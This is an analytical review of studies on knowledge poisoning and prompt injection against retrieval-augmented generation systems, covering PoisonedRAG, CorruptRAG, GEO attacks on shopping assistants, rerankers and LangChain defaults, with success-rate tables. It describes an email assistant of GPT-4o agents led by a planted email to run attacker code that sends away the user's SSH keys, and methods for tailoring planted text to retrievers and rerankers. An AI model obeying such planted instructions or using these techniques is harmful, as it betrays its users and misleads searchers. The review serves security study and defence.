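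Some attacks require more knowledge of the retriever than others. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever and 64% when the attacker had its full parameters. Planted texts that resemble the question in ordinary words seem to work well with any good retriever. Chang and colleagues fitted their texts to a particular embedding model, which requires the attacker to submit texts to that model and see the vectors. This is cheap for commercial models, at 21 cents per target question for one of OpenAI's. But the attacker has to know or guess which model the system uses. Text prepared on a small model from the Qwen family reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. Text prepared on OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across the models tested,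 so text prepared on the wrong model can still be retrieved.

A few attacks target any question that contains a chosen word, so the attacker doesn't need the full question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested three such attacks, which try to make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time and BadRAG 35%, while Phantom never did. The researchers then changed the retriever's score from the cosine to the dot product, which doesn't divide by the lengths of the vectors. BadRAG's success rate rose to 81% and Phantom's to 97%. Developers might choose between these two measures without considering security, and researchers who test only one could conclude either that Phantom is useless or that it nearly always works.

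### The email agent

Chang and colleagues also tested whether adapted text changed the system's answers. In ordinary question answering, they tried to make the system reply "Yes" to every question, excluding questions it already answered "Yes" without the planted text. Across 11 open models and the same 11 corpora, a single planted text often succeeded on nearly all the remaining questions.

Their best-known result is an attack on an email assistant. They took one user's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a large public archive of a bankrupt company's email, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that this user might often ask. For each question, they added one malicious email to the mailbox. The assistant was a team of GPT-4o agents, in which a coordinator passed work to others that could search the mailbox, write code or run it. They counted the attack as a success if the assistant ran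 the attacker's code and sent away the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

Accounts of the result differ slightly. The abstract, including the version on the USENIX site, has "over 80%", and the introduction has "up to 80%". The results table gives 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points over five repetitions. That is about 40 successes in 50 runs, and "up to 80%" is the more accurate wording, because it is the highest of several figures for the same task:

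| Way of getting the email read | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the model's input by the experimenter | 58% | 54% |
| Retrieved; text includes the user's question | 56% | 56% |
| Retrieved; text adapted to the embedding model | 72% | 42% |
| Retrieved; both | 80% | 36% |

The retriever returned the malicious email every time in the last three rows, so the variation comes from what the agents did with it. The combination that worked best on GPT-4o worked worst on GPT-4o-mini. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only ten questions and the standard deviations run as high as 23 points, but they are a reason not to assume that the 80% figure holds for email assistants in general. When a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, the code ran in only 2% to 4% of cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work is part of the danger, because the agent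 that runs the code gets it from another agent and never receives the suspicious email.

The first row shows a fixed-context test. Its rate is well below the full pipeline's 80% on GPT-4o, but above the full pipeline's 36% on GPT-4o-mini. Skipping retrieval can therefore lead a researcher to underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because the retrieved text differs from the text the researcher would have pasted in.

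The experiment is realistic in several respects. The malicious message competed with real ones in the mailbox, the questions were on everyday business subjects, and the agents often reworded them before searching. Outsiders can also send email to real mailboxes. The experiment is less realistic in that the attacker knew the questions and could query the embedding model, and the mailbox had no spam filter or other defence.

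### Adding correct answers to the corpus

If an attack's success depends on competition from other texts, a corpus with more correct texts should be safer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested this with RAG Security Bench, which runs 13 attacks on five question sets and on two enlarged versions of each. The medium version adds five correct texts for every target question, and the large version adds 30. By default, the retriever returns five passages and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer.

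The table below shows the attack success rate (ASR) of three attacks on Natural Questions. The figure in brackets is the share of the top five retrieved texts that were planted. In the white-box attack, the planted text contains an overt instruction and the attacker knows the retriever's parameters. CorruptRAG-AK is the version of CorruptRAG that reads more like ordinary information.

| Attack | Original corpus | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
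|---|---|---|---|
| White-box prompt injection | 97% (93%) | 14% (26%) | 10% (11%) |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

The medium enlargement adds only 500 texts to a corpus of 2.7 million, an increase of about 0.02%. It weakened the attacks far more than a 210-fold increase in general Wikipedia text did in *SilentRetrieval*.

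Correct texts reduced the attacks' success in two ways. They pushed planted texts out of the results, which is the main reason the white-box attack succeeded less often. They also gave the generator correct information to use in its answers. After the medium enlargement, PoisonedRAG's texts still filled nearly half of the places in the results, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time, so the generator must often have received the false passages and based its answer on the correct ones. CorruptRAG-AK's texts filled slightly fewer places, yet the attack succeeded on half of the questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute this to its design, which makes each text persuasive by itself, so the attack depends less on having a majority.

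The enlarged corpora probably don't resemble any real one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts, and the researchers put the exact target question at the start of each, which gives the defender the retrieval advantage that the attacker usually has. They also added texts only for the questions under attack. A real defender wouldn't know which questions those were and would have to add texts for every question. FAQ pages do use questions as headings, but a real corpus seldom contains 30 texts that begin with the same question in the user's exact words.

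The original corpus may be unrealistic in the other direction. For most of the target questions, the clean system retrieved only one correct text among its top five. Wikipedia tends to state a fact in a few places, whereas a web search might find dozens of pages that agree on it. The enlarged versions are probably more realistic for popular questions on the open web. The original is more realistic for a fact such as a company's reimbursement limit, which may appear in only one document. In such cases, the attacker's text also faces the least competition from correct texts.

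The size of the effect also varies with the retriever and the method. In a separate run on the medium enlargement, the researchers replaced their retriever, Contriever, with a version further trained on MS-MARCO. The white-box attack's success rate rose from 15% to 36%, and CorruptRAG-AK's from 46% to 74%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had earlier tested a defence that supplies extra correct texts, and reported that CorruptRAG-AK's success rate fell only from 95% to 81%. Redundancy seems to protect a system, since every attack in the benchmark's table became less successful, but none of these experiments shows how much protection to expect from a corpus that nobody has prepared for the test.

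### Systems that search selectively or hold a conversation

The basic pipeline searches once for every question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also ran the attacks on six designs that are more complex, and planted texts written for the basic pipeline still worked on most of them. The clear exception was FLARE, which first lets the model answer from memory and searches only if the model assigns a low probability to its answer. On the original Natural Questions corpus, FLARE cut the success rate of the white-box attack from 97% to 4% and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 88% to 12%.

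Selective searching alone doesn't protect a system. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier to decide whether a question needs a search, and the white-box attack still succeeded 97% of the time, presumably because the classifier sent most of these questions to the retriever. FLARE's advantage may also depend on the kind of question. Natural Questions consists of general-knowledge questions whose answers a large model has often learned in training, so it can do without the documents. It couldn't answer a question about last week's news or a company's travel policy from memory, and developers add retrieval for questions like these. Even on general knowledge, FLARE answered fewer questions correctly than the basic pipeline (77% against 89%) during a PoisonedRAG attack with 30 correct texts per question in the corpus.

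The attacks were also less effective in conversation. The researchers had a language model turn each target question into a five-turn dialogue that led up to it, and the system used the whole dialogue to rewrite the last turn as a search query. The planted texts had been written for the original wording, so they matched the new query less well. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the white-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 16%, and CorruptRAG-AK's fell from 88% to 48%. But these attackers didn't adjust their texts to the rewriting, and the email experiment suggests that rewriting is a weaker obstacle to more carefully adapted text.

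In the conversational tests, the benchmark reports success rates between 20% and 73% for the three attacks that target questions containing a chosen word, even though the retriever returned almost none of their texts. These attacks are meant to make the system answer "I don't know", and it evidently gave that answer for other reasons, so these results are not evidence about attacks.

### One attack, many success rates

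PoisonedRAG's reported success rate varies between tests, which limits how far any single figure can be trusted. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the attack as a baseline, with one planted text per question and Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. It succeeded on 34% of target questions from Natural Questions, 33% from HotpotQA and 14% from MS-MARCO. All the results in the next table are for Natural Questions, and in each case the attacker knows the target question and the system normally reads five passages.

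| Test | Planted texts per question | Generator | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues, original corpus | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 62% |
| The same, in conversation | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 44% |
| The same, with FLARE | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 11% |
| The same, 30 correct texts added | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 3% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 69% |
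| The same, correct texts added | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 34% |

The corpus alone can't explain the spread in success rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues used the original code and got 62% where Zou and colleagues had 97%, although retrieval worked almost perfectly. They couldn't repeat the test exactly because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. When they used a stronger model to write the planted texts, the rate rose to 84%. The table's higher rate for one planted text (69%) than for five (62%) is almost certainly an accident of comparing separate experiments, which used different target questions and similarity measures.

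These studies agree more than their headline rates suggest. A retriever is unlikely to return a bare instruction that someone has left in a large collection without considering what users will ask, and Chang and colleagues' zero rate is good evidence of that. It offers only weak protection against an attacker who knows roughly what users will ask and writes text to match, particularly if few genuine documents answer the question. The high rates for such attackers are credible within the studies' assumptions, but they don't show how many real attackers could meet those assumptions.

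Most of the evidence also comes from systems with a single retriever that ranks texts by their vectors. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against rerankers or against systems that combine vector search with word matching, and they acknowledge that either could weaken it.

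## Following the planted text through retrieval, reranking and generation

Most tests of retrieval leave out the reranker, so they can't measure how often a planted text gets past the retriever but fails to reach the generator. The best evidence on this step comes from research on AI shopping assistants, where sellers have a motive to alter their own listings. This research studies generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of editing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. GEO methods range from clearer writing to prompt injection.

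In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest success rates in the field. They collected the top ten Amazon search results for products in 15 categories, altered the text of the last result and gave the list to four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. With the best version of their attack, CORE, the models ranked the altered product first 80.3% of the time. Without the attack, the models never ranked that product in the top five.

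Jin and colleagues kept the search results fixed, so the altered product was always on the list. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 GEO studies, points out that such a test estimates the effect of an edit once the product has been retrieved, not its total effect on the pipeline. In a live search, the edit itself might keep the product from being retrieved.

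### Seven attacks in two settings

Yin and colleagues ran seven attacks on their shopping assistant twice, once with the list of candidates frozen and once with the altered listing put back in the search index. Their queries come from ESCI, an Amazon dataset in which people labelled how well products match searches. The researchers kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products, then drew 200 for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, which compares vectors. Ten listings go to the reranker and five of those go to the generator, which recommends three. Qwen3-8B is both the reranker and the generator.

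For each query, the attacker alters a listing that the clean system ranks sixth or tenth after reranking. Neither would normally reach the generator, so the success rate without an attack is zero. Three indicators then track the altered listing:

- Retrieval survival: the listing is among the retriever's ten.
- Reranking exposure: the listing is among the five that reach the generator.
- Generation success: the product's title is among the three recommendations.

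The attacks differ in how much access they assume. Instruction override adds the same command to every listing and needs no access to any model. In TAP and two versions of CORE, CORE-reason and CORE-review, the attacker can query the target model, and a second language model revises the text based on the results. The other three, STS, SRP and RAF, are gradient-based, so they assume the attacker has the target model's weights and can calculate which changes to the text make the desired answer more likely.

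In the frozen setting, the altered listing keeps its old place among the ten candidates, and the reranker can then move it up or down. The difference between the two settings therefore measures the effect of retrieval alone, including where the retriever places the listing. One passage in the paper instead describes the frozen setting as swapping the altered listing into the set that the clean system gives the generator, which would leave out reranking as well, but the pseudocode and the results show that the reranker still runs.

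### Two attacks with the dense retriever

These are the results for two of the attacks on listings that started in tenth place:

| Attack | Setting | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Frozen list | 100% | 73.5% | 46.0% |
| Instruction override | Full pipeline | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| CORE-reason | Frozen list | 100% | 65.0% | 54.5% |
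| CORE-reason | Full pipeline | 98.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% |

Dividing each full-pipeline rate by the one before it gives the conditional rates. With instruction override, the retriever returned 136 of the 200 altered listings, 51 of those reached the generator, and the generator recommended 35 of the 51. With CORE-reason, the numbers were 197, 145 and 118. The end-to-end rates are therefore

instruction override: 0.68 × 0.375 × 0.69 ≈ 0.175

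CORE-reason: 0.985 × 0.74 × 0.81 ≈ 0.59

The frozen test overstated the success rate of instruction override by 28.5 percentage points and understated that of CORE-reason by 4.5. The two attacks had fairly similar success rates in the frozen test, but in the full pipeline CORE-reason succeeded more than three times as often as instruction override.

A gap of 4.5 points is only nine queries, which could be chance. However, CORE-reason also did better in the full pipeline with BM25, and the gap was larger for listings that started in sixth place. With the dense retriever, its success rate on those listings rose from 55.0% to 75.5%. Yin and colleagues explain that CORE-reason's text tends to repeat the shopper's query, so the retriever scores the listing higher. Instruction override adds words unrelated to the product, which makes the listing a worse match.

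Harmless edits can also lower a document's ranking. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a full pipeline over 171,003 web documents, with BM25 as the retriever. For each query, they picked a document that had reached the generator, asked a language model to rewrite its main text without showing it the query, and re-indexed the document. Averaged over ten rewriting styles, the share of these documents in the retriever's top 20 fell from 58% to 53%, and 16% of the documents no longer reached the generator.

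Almost any change to the text would cause some of this loss. Kim and colleagues picked only documents that had already reached the generator, so a change could only keep them there or make them drop out. Every listing in the shopping experiment likewise began among the ten candidates, so at retrieval it could only stay or drop out. Yin and colleagues had no comparison group of listings with harmless text added, so their results don't show how much of the loss at retrieval is specific to attacks.

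### Why the reranker both helps and hinders attacks

Qwen3-8B reads the listings when it reranks them, so an attacker's text can influence it at that stage too. To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues kept the ten candidates fixed and added one step at a time. Adding a reranker that reordered the ten listings and passed on all of them raised average success over the seven attacks by 16.5 points. Instruction override, TAP and the two versions of CORE moved their listings from tenth place to between third and fourth on average, where the generator was more likely to recommend them.

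Cutting the list to five then lowered average success by 4.6 points. TAP lost 17 points because the reranker often ranked its listings sixth to tenth, so the cut removed them before they reached the generator, where TAP's text is very effective. Instruction override lost almost nothing because its listings nearly always either reached the top five or would have failed anyway.

The reranker and the generator also favour different positions. Yin and colleagues moved each altered listing between sixth and tenth place in the input and left the other eight listings where they were. From sixth place, instruction override got a listing into the reranker's top three 31% of the time, and from tenth place 66%. The generator, given the same ten listings directly, recommended the product 13% of the time from sixth place and 11% from tenth. For CORE-reason, moving from sixth to tenth place raised the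 reranker's rate from 43% to 59% and lowered the generator's from 39% to 31%. (These rates are for the listings that the clean system ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers.)

Yin and colleagues connect the reranker's preference to a known tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a long input, and the generator's preference to a known bias towards the first items in a list. The same model does both jobs, so the difference presumably comes from the prompts. The reranker's prompt presents the listings in separate messages and asks for an ordering of all ten, while the generator's prompt presents them in a single list and asks for the best three.

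Position may also explain why the success rate of instruction override fell further than retrieval losses alone would predict. If the attack had lost only the 32% of listings that the retriever dropped, its success rate with the dense retriever should have fallen from 46% to about 31% (0.68 × 0.46). It fell to 17.5%. The frozen test holds the altered listing in tenth place, where the command works well. In the full pipeline, many of the listings that survived retrieval may have landed nearer the middle, where it works less well. Yin and colleagues tried only two positions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

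### Did earlier tests overstate the attacks?

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests "substantially overstated" how well these attacks work. Their comparison of the frozen list with the full pipeline supports this for some attacks. But their frozen test includes a reranker, which the earlier tests lacked. The earlier tests more closely resemble the part of the position experiment in which all ten listings went straight to the generator. The table below gives the success rates for listings in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

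| Attack | Generator only | Frozen list with reranker | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Average | 21.9% | 30.0% | 22.7% |

On average, the full pipeline was about as easy to attack as the generator alone. TAP was the only attack that did much worse in the full pipeline. Both versions of CORE did much better, because the reranker's promotion outweighed the losses at retrieval. The starting position also matters. With the dense retriever, average success for listings that the clean system ranked sixth was 31.4% with the list frozen and 34.1% in the full pipeline. So you can't get the full-pipeline rate by subtracting a fixed amount from the frozen-list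 rate.

The table also shows that retrieval does not explain the difference between these results and those of Jin and colleagues. In their tests, CORE got the last of ten products into the top three 86.6% of the time. In the generator-only test, the closest match, it did so about 30% of the time. The two experiments used different models, prompts and product data, and any of these could be responsible. The fall from 80% to 59% is therefore not a reliable measure of the protection that retrieval and reranking provide, particularly since the 80% counts only first places and the 59% counts any place in the top three.

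### Gradient attacks and fair comparison

With either retriever, the three gradient-based attacks succeeded on at most 2.5% of the tenth-ranked listings. They succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time even when the generator received the listings directly, so retrieval and reranking can't be the main reason they failed. Yin and colleagues nonetheless describe the attacks as collapsing before they reach the generator. About a quarter of the attempts did fail at retrieval, and the reranker rarely promoted the rest.

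The attacks were unlikely to succeed in this pipeline. An attacker who uses gradients tunes the text to make one model give a particular answer to a particular prompt, not to make a retriever match the text to the query or a reranker place it near the top. Using the same model for reranking and generation helps the attacker less than one might expect, because the reranker has a different prompt and must return an ordering of numbered passages, while the attacker tuned the text for a list of product titles.

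Even small mismatches of format might spoil such finely tuned text. The appendix to *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation, notes that RAF's tuning prompt asks the model for a ranked list in JSON. SRP's released code tunes the attack on Llama 3.1 but formats the prompts for the older Llama 2. Jin and colleagues had tuned RAF and SRP on Llama 3.1 8B and found that both generally outperformed the simplest version of CORE on commercial models. Near-zero results on the same model that the attacker tuned against therefore suggest a mismatch between attack and test as much as a general weakness of gradient attacks.

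A fair comparison would let each attacker prepare for the system under test, with a similar budget and the same knowledge of its retriever, reranker and prompts. Running published attacks unchanged is still useful because it shows whether someone could copy an existing method and expect it to work. But their failure doesn't show that the pipeline would stop an attack designed for it.

### One model, one shop

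Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model family on one kind of search. They chose Qwen3-8B partly because the same team had found it vulnerable in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). That earlier study tried override commands on rerankers from several families. Larger models were generally easier to hijack, while Flan-T5, which has an older encoder-decoder design, resisted well. Override commands might therefore raise a listing's rank much less in a shopping assistant with a different reranker. Repeating the pipeline experiment with other models is complicated because each model ranks the clean listings differently, so different products take sixth and tenth place and the results are no longer matched.

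The sample of products is also artificial. For the listings in tenth place, the researchers chose equal numbers of exact matches, substitutes, complements (such as a case for a phone) and irrelevant products, although complements make up only about 5% of the original data. This allows comparison of the four groups, but the overall success rates are not estimates for an ordinary page of search results.

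The assistant also had no ratings, reviews or sales history, and it never rewrote the shopper's query. Rewriting the query might weaken CORE-reason, which benefits from repeating the query's words, though Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

### Attacks designed with the reranker in mind

Yin and colleagues infer from these results, and from a detector that learned to recognise all seven attacks, that the threat is "narrower than reported". Their inference depends on attackers continuing to use methods that ignore the reranker. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that take the reranker into account.

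Yang and colleagues studied knowledge poisoning using 500 questions each from Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. The retriever passed 100 candidates to a reranker, which passed five to the generator. The attacker knew each question and planted five texts for it. They compared earlier attacks with two of their own: P²A, which assumes no access to any part of the system, and P³A, which assumes that the attacker knows the reranker's parameters. The results below are for Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator and MiniLM, a small relevance model, as the reranker.

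| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Overt instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| P²A | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| P³A | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The first three rows support the view that tests without a reranker exaggerate the danger. The last two show how much of the protection disappears when the attacker expects a reranker. P²A is more worrying in one respect, because it reached 63.0% with no inside knowledge. Both attacks were weaker on MS-MARCO, at 40.6% and 53.0%, and reached about 73% on HotpotQA.

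These results depend on some generous assumptions about the attacker, but relaxing some of them did not make the attacks fail. With one planted text instead of five, P³A still succeeded on 58.6% of the Natural Questions targets and 31.6% of the MS-MARCO ones. Its rate on Natural Questions fell to 48.6% when BM25 replaced the dense retriever, and only to 63.8% when the user's question was rewritten before the search. The second result is some evidence that a query rewriter, which the shopping experiment lacked, would not have stopped a well-prepared attacker there. However, all of these attackers knew the question in advance, and the study did not test one who had to guess the topic.

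Other assumptions favour the defender. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reranker on 1,000 further questions of the same kind. They also describe adding the user's question to every candidate before reranking, which removes the advantage an attacker gains by including it in the planted text. A developer who installs a standard reranker might not do either, and might get less protection from the earlier attacks than the table suggests.

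The type of reranker probably explains why overt instructions had such different results in the two studies. MiniLM only scores how relevant a passage is to a question and isn't trained to follow instructions, so a command is irrelevant text to it. Qwen3-8B can follow the command and move the listing up. Replacing a relevance model with a more capable language model could improve ordinary search results but also allow prompt injection to work during reranking as well as generation.

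Yang and colleagues also adapted an earlier attack, CorruptRAG-AS, to the reranker, and its success rate rose from 3.0% to 42.4%. Anyone who had tested only the original version would have concluded that the reranker stopped the attack almost completely. Similarly, the claim of a narrower threat holds for the gradient-based attacks and the fixed override command as Yin and colleagues ran them, but those tests provide little evidence about sellers who write for the whole pipeline. CORE-reason already got a tenth-ranked product recommended more than half the time.

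## Tests on applications built with standard developer frameworks

Developers can build a question-answering application over a set of documents by writing a short program that joins components from a framework such as LangChain, LlamaIndex or Haystack. De Stefano and colleagues chose these three for their 2024 study because articles and discussions on Medium and Reddit recommended them most often. When researchers test an application built this way, most of the settings come from the framework's documentation, so the researchers have less room to choose settings that make an attack or a defence look more effective than it is.

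### From file to prompt

Research corpora such as Natural Questions usually enter the pipeline as plain text. Real applications start with web pages, PDFs and Word files, which a framework's document loader converts to text. The loader therefore determines whether text hidden from human readers ends up in the database.

Next comes the splitter. LangChain's cuts the text at line breaks, then at spaces if a piece is still too long, and finally at the size limit. A cut through the middle of a planted instruction can leave the model with half a command. It can also separate the command from the words that made the passage match the question, so that the retriever returns only the harmless part. Overlap between chunks reduces this risk, for planted and genuine passages alike. Suppose a splitter simply cuts chunks of c characters with an overlap of o. For a passage of L characters at a random position,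 where L is between o and c, the probability that no chunk contains all of it is

P(broken) = (L − o) / (c − o)

With the default settings in *Rag 'n Roll* (c = 1,000 and o = 200), a 600-character passage is split between chunks half the time. With 700-character chunks and the same overlap, this rises to 80%. A splitter that looks for line breaks first will give results that differ from the formula, but chunk size still matters a great deal for text that works only as a whole.

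Finally, the framework has to pass the retrieved chunks to the model. LangChain's documentation describes four ways to do this, each with its own default prompt.

| Mode | What the model does | What happens to a planted chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Stuff | Reads all the chunks in one prompt | It arrives word for word, next to any genuine chunks |
| Refine | Answers from the first chunk, then revises the answer with each later one | It arrives word for word, but later chunks can change the answer |
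| Map reduce | Answers from each chunk separately, then merges the answers | The final step receives an answer based on it, without the original text |
| Map rerank | Answers from each chunk separately, scores the answers and keeps the best | The model reads it with nothing to contradict it, but its answer must get the top score |

The choice of mode probably matters more for instructions than for false facts. In map reduce, a wrong date passes easily from a partial answer into the final one, but a command works only if the model follows it while reading that single chunk or copies it into the partial answer. De Stefano and colleagues tested all four modes, but only with false facts.

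### The default application in *Rag 'n Roll*

To find out what a typical developer would build, De Stefano and colleagues read each framework's quick-start tutorials, API documentation and pages on question answering over documents. They noted the default or recommended value of every setting that could change what the model reads. They then built the application in LangChain. The default configuration uses a small embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and puts all six retrieved chunks into one prompt for Llama 3 8B at temperature 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible.

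The questions come from a subset of Natural Questions with very short answers, which are easy to check by matching text. For each question, the researchers collected the Wikipedia page that contains the answer, and GPT-4 wrote a false answer and a document supporting it. GPT-4 also wrote variants of the true and false answers so that the matching would recognise, for example, a date in another format. The researchers dropped one of the 120 questions because it gave away its own answer. The knowledge base holds the 119 genuine pages and 3,000 unrelated ones, and the researchers added the planted documents for one kind of attack at a time.

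Because models can often answer questions in the Natural Questions dataset from memory, De Stefano and colleagues had GPT-4 reword every question. Every model except GPT-4 did better on the original wording, which suggests that memory had been helping. They used the reworded questions from then on, which also fits their assumption that the attacker doesn't know the exact wording.

### One false document

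With no attack, the application answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. It answered most of the others with replies such as "I don't know", and about 9% of all its answers were wrong or incoherent.

De Stefano and colleagues then planted one document per question, leaving GPT-4's text unchanged. The application gave only the false answer to 19.3% of the questions, a mixture of the true and false answers to 18.5%, and only the true answer to 42.9%.

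These documents were articles about the subject of the question, rather than bare instructions like those Chang and colleagues planted, so the retriever could find them without adaptation. On average, a document's chunks took about two of the six places in the prompt. The documents also faced little competition, because the corpus normally had only one page with the right answer.

The researchers next tried to make the documents rank higher. They found 11 papers on such attacks, but only three came with usable code. Two of those three methods, ASC and PAT, use the internals of a ranking model to compute text to add to a document. The third, IDEM, has a language model write the added text. A fourth, simpler method, Query+, includes the target question in the document. In a fifth, which the researchers call SEO-inspired, a small language model rewrites the whole document.

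The table shows the results for the default application and for a second configuration that the researchers designed to resist attack. "False or mixed" also counts answers that contained both the true and the false claim. ASC has two versions.

| Planted document | Default: false only | Default: false or mixed | Resistant: false only | Resistant: false or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 19.3% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
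| ASC, aggressive | 18.5% | 33.6% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| ASC, natural | 18.5% | 31.9% | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| PAT | 24.4% | 42.0% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| IDEM | 37.0% | 53.0% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| Query+ | 38.7% | 58.0% | 31.9% | 36.1% |

The abstract's summary of around 40%, or up to 60% with mixed answers, is generous, because only IDEM and Query+ came close to 40% in the default application. ASC did no better than an unadapted document. With 119 questions, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the test can distinguish Query+ from ASC but not from IDEM.

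The simplest attack therefore did as well as any in the table. ASC may have failed because it was tuned to a different ranking model, since its documents took only 1.97 of the six places in the prompt, compared with 1.92 for unadapted documents and 2.64 for Query+.

Some of the attacks' success came from questions that the application couldn't answer anyway. Under Query+, the share of answers containing neither the true nor the false claim fell from 25.2% to 3.4%, while the share with only the true answer fell from 74.8% to 38.7%. In net terms, about 22 of the 58 points in the "false or mixed" column came from questions that had no recognisable answer until the planted document supplied one. A false answer to such a question is still harmful, perhaps more so than a contradiction, because the user has no correct answer to compare it with. But the success rate depends partly on how well the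 application worked before the attack.

*Rag 'n Roll* mainly tests knowledge poisoning. De Stefano and colleagues call their attacks "indirect prompt manipulation", but the planted documents state false facts and seldom, if ever, tell the model to do anything. The results therefore don't show how often the application would obey a planted instruction. That rate could be much higher or lower than the rate for false facts.

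### Changing the settings

De Stefano and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. They tried chunks of 400 to 1,800 characters, overlaps of up to 800, one to 12 retrieved chunks, several retrievers and rerankers, five language models, the four answering modes, and two settings that control randomness.

Most of these settings made little difference. Larger chunks and overlaps helped slightly, both with and without an attack. Vector retrievers generally did better than BM25. Retrieving fewer chunks helped the attacker, since a short list is more likely to contain only planted text. The BGE reranker made attacks succeed less often but also halved the share of correct answers on a clean knowledge base. Map reduce also resisted attacks, but this is of little use because it was even less accurate, with only about 20% of answers correct before any attack.

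The resistant configuration combines the settings that did best individually: 1,200-character chunks with a 600-character overlap, a larger OpenAI embedding model, 12 retrieved chunks and GPT-4. De Stefano and colleagues conclude that it did little to reduce malicious answers and describe RAG parameters as "largely ineffective" against these attacks. Their conclusion is fair if only purely false answers count. By that measure, the success rate of Query+ fell from 38.7% to 31.9%, and the SEO-inspired attack still succeeded 42.9% of the time.

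The conclusion is too pessimistic if mixed answers count as well. By that measure, Query+ fell from 58.0% to 36.1% and PAT from 42.0% to 23.5%. Under Query+, users got only the true answer in 61.3% of cases, up from 38.7%. Retrieving 12 chunks probably helped, because planted text then made up about a third of what the model read under Query+, down from 44%. GPT-4 may also have known many of the answers already. Several settings changed at once, so the results don't show which one was responsible.

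Adding documents had a clearer effect. For 20 of the questions, the researchers collected more genuine pages through Google and had GPT-4 write more versions of the false document. Two unadapted false documents succeeded about as often as one adapted document. Six succeeded about 60% of the time when there was one genuine page with the answer, but about 45% of the time when there were four genuine pages. These figures are rough because they come from 20 questions, but Zhang and colleagues also found in RAG Security Bench that correct texts make attacks less successful.

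### Newer models and smaller chunks

*Rag 'n Roll* is now an old test. The researchers consulted the documentation in April 2024, and the newest models they used, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also from 2024. A search found no repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. The exact percentages may no longer hold, and the defaults may have changed.

The closest recent evidence is from *Confundo*. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also studied false facts but built their own pipeline. They argue that earlier tests used documents so short that splitting hardly affected them, so they planted a short passage inside a longer, innocent document. They chose the settings as a careful developer might, by measuring accuracy on sample questions, and settled on retrieving three chunks of 128 tokens (roughly 500 characters) each.

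Under these conditions, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books with Llama 3 8B. Rewording the questions cut the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%. The researchers' own attack, designed to withstand splitting and rewording, reached 88%, and rewording the questions reduced this by only 7%. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across a range of generators, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer, much more capable model gave no real protection.

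Chunk size mattered much less in *Rag 'n Roll*, probably because the attacker there wrote the whole document. When a splitter cuts up an article devoted to a false claim, several of the pieces may still support it, whereas a single passage planted in someone else's article can lose its effect with one cut. Tuning an application for quality doesn't necessarily make it safer. The accurate settings Hu and colleagues found retrieve half as many chunks as the default in *Rag 'n Roll*, where retrieving fewer chunks favoured the attacker.

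### Planted instructions in LangChain

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, tested instructions in LangChain but stopped before the model wrote an answer. They put an instruction inside a paragraph from SQuAD 2.0, mixed that paragraph with unrelated ones, and ran the text through LangChain's splitter and a popular embedding model. They counted an attack as successful only if the retriever returned the whole planted text in one piece. They ran 500 trials for each combination of attack and settings.

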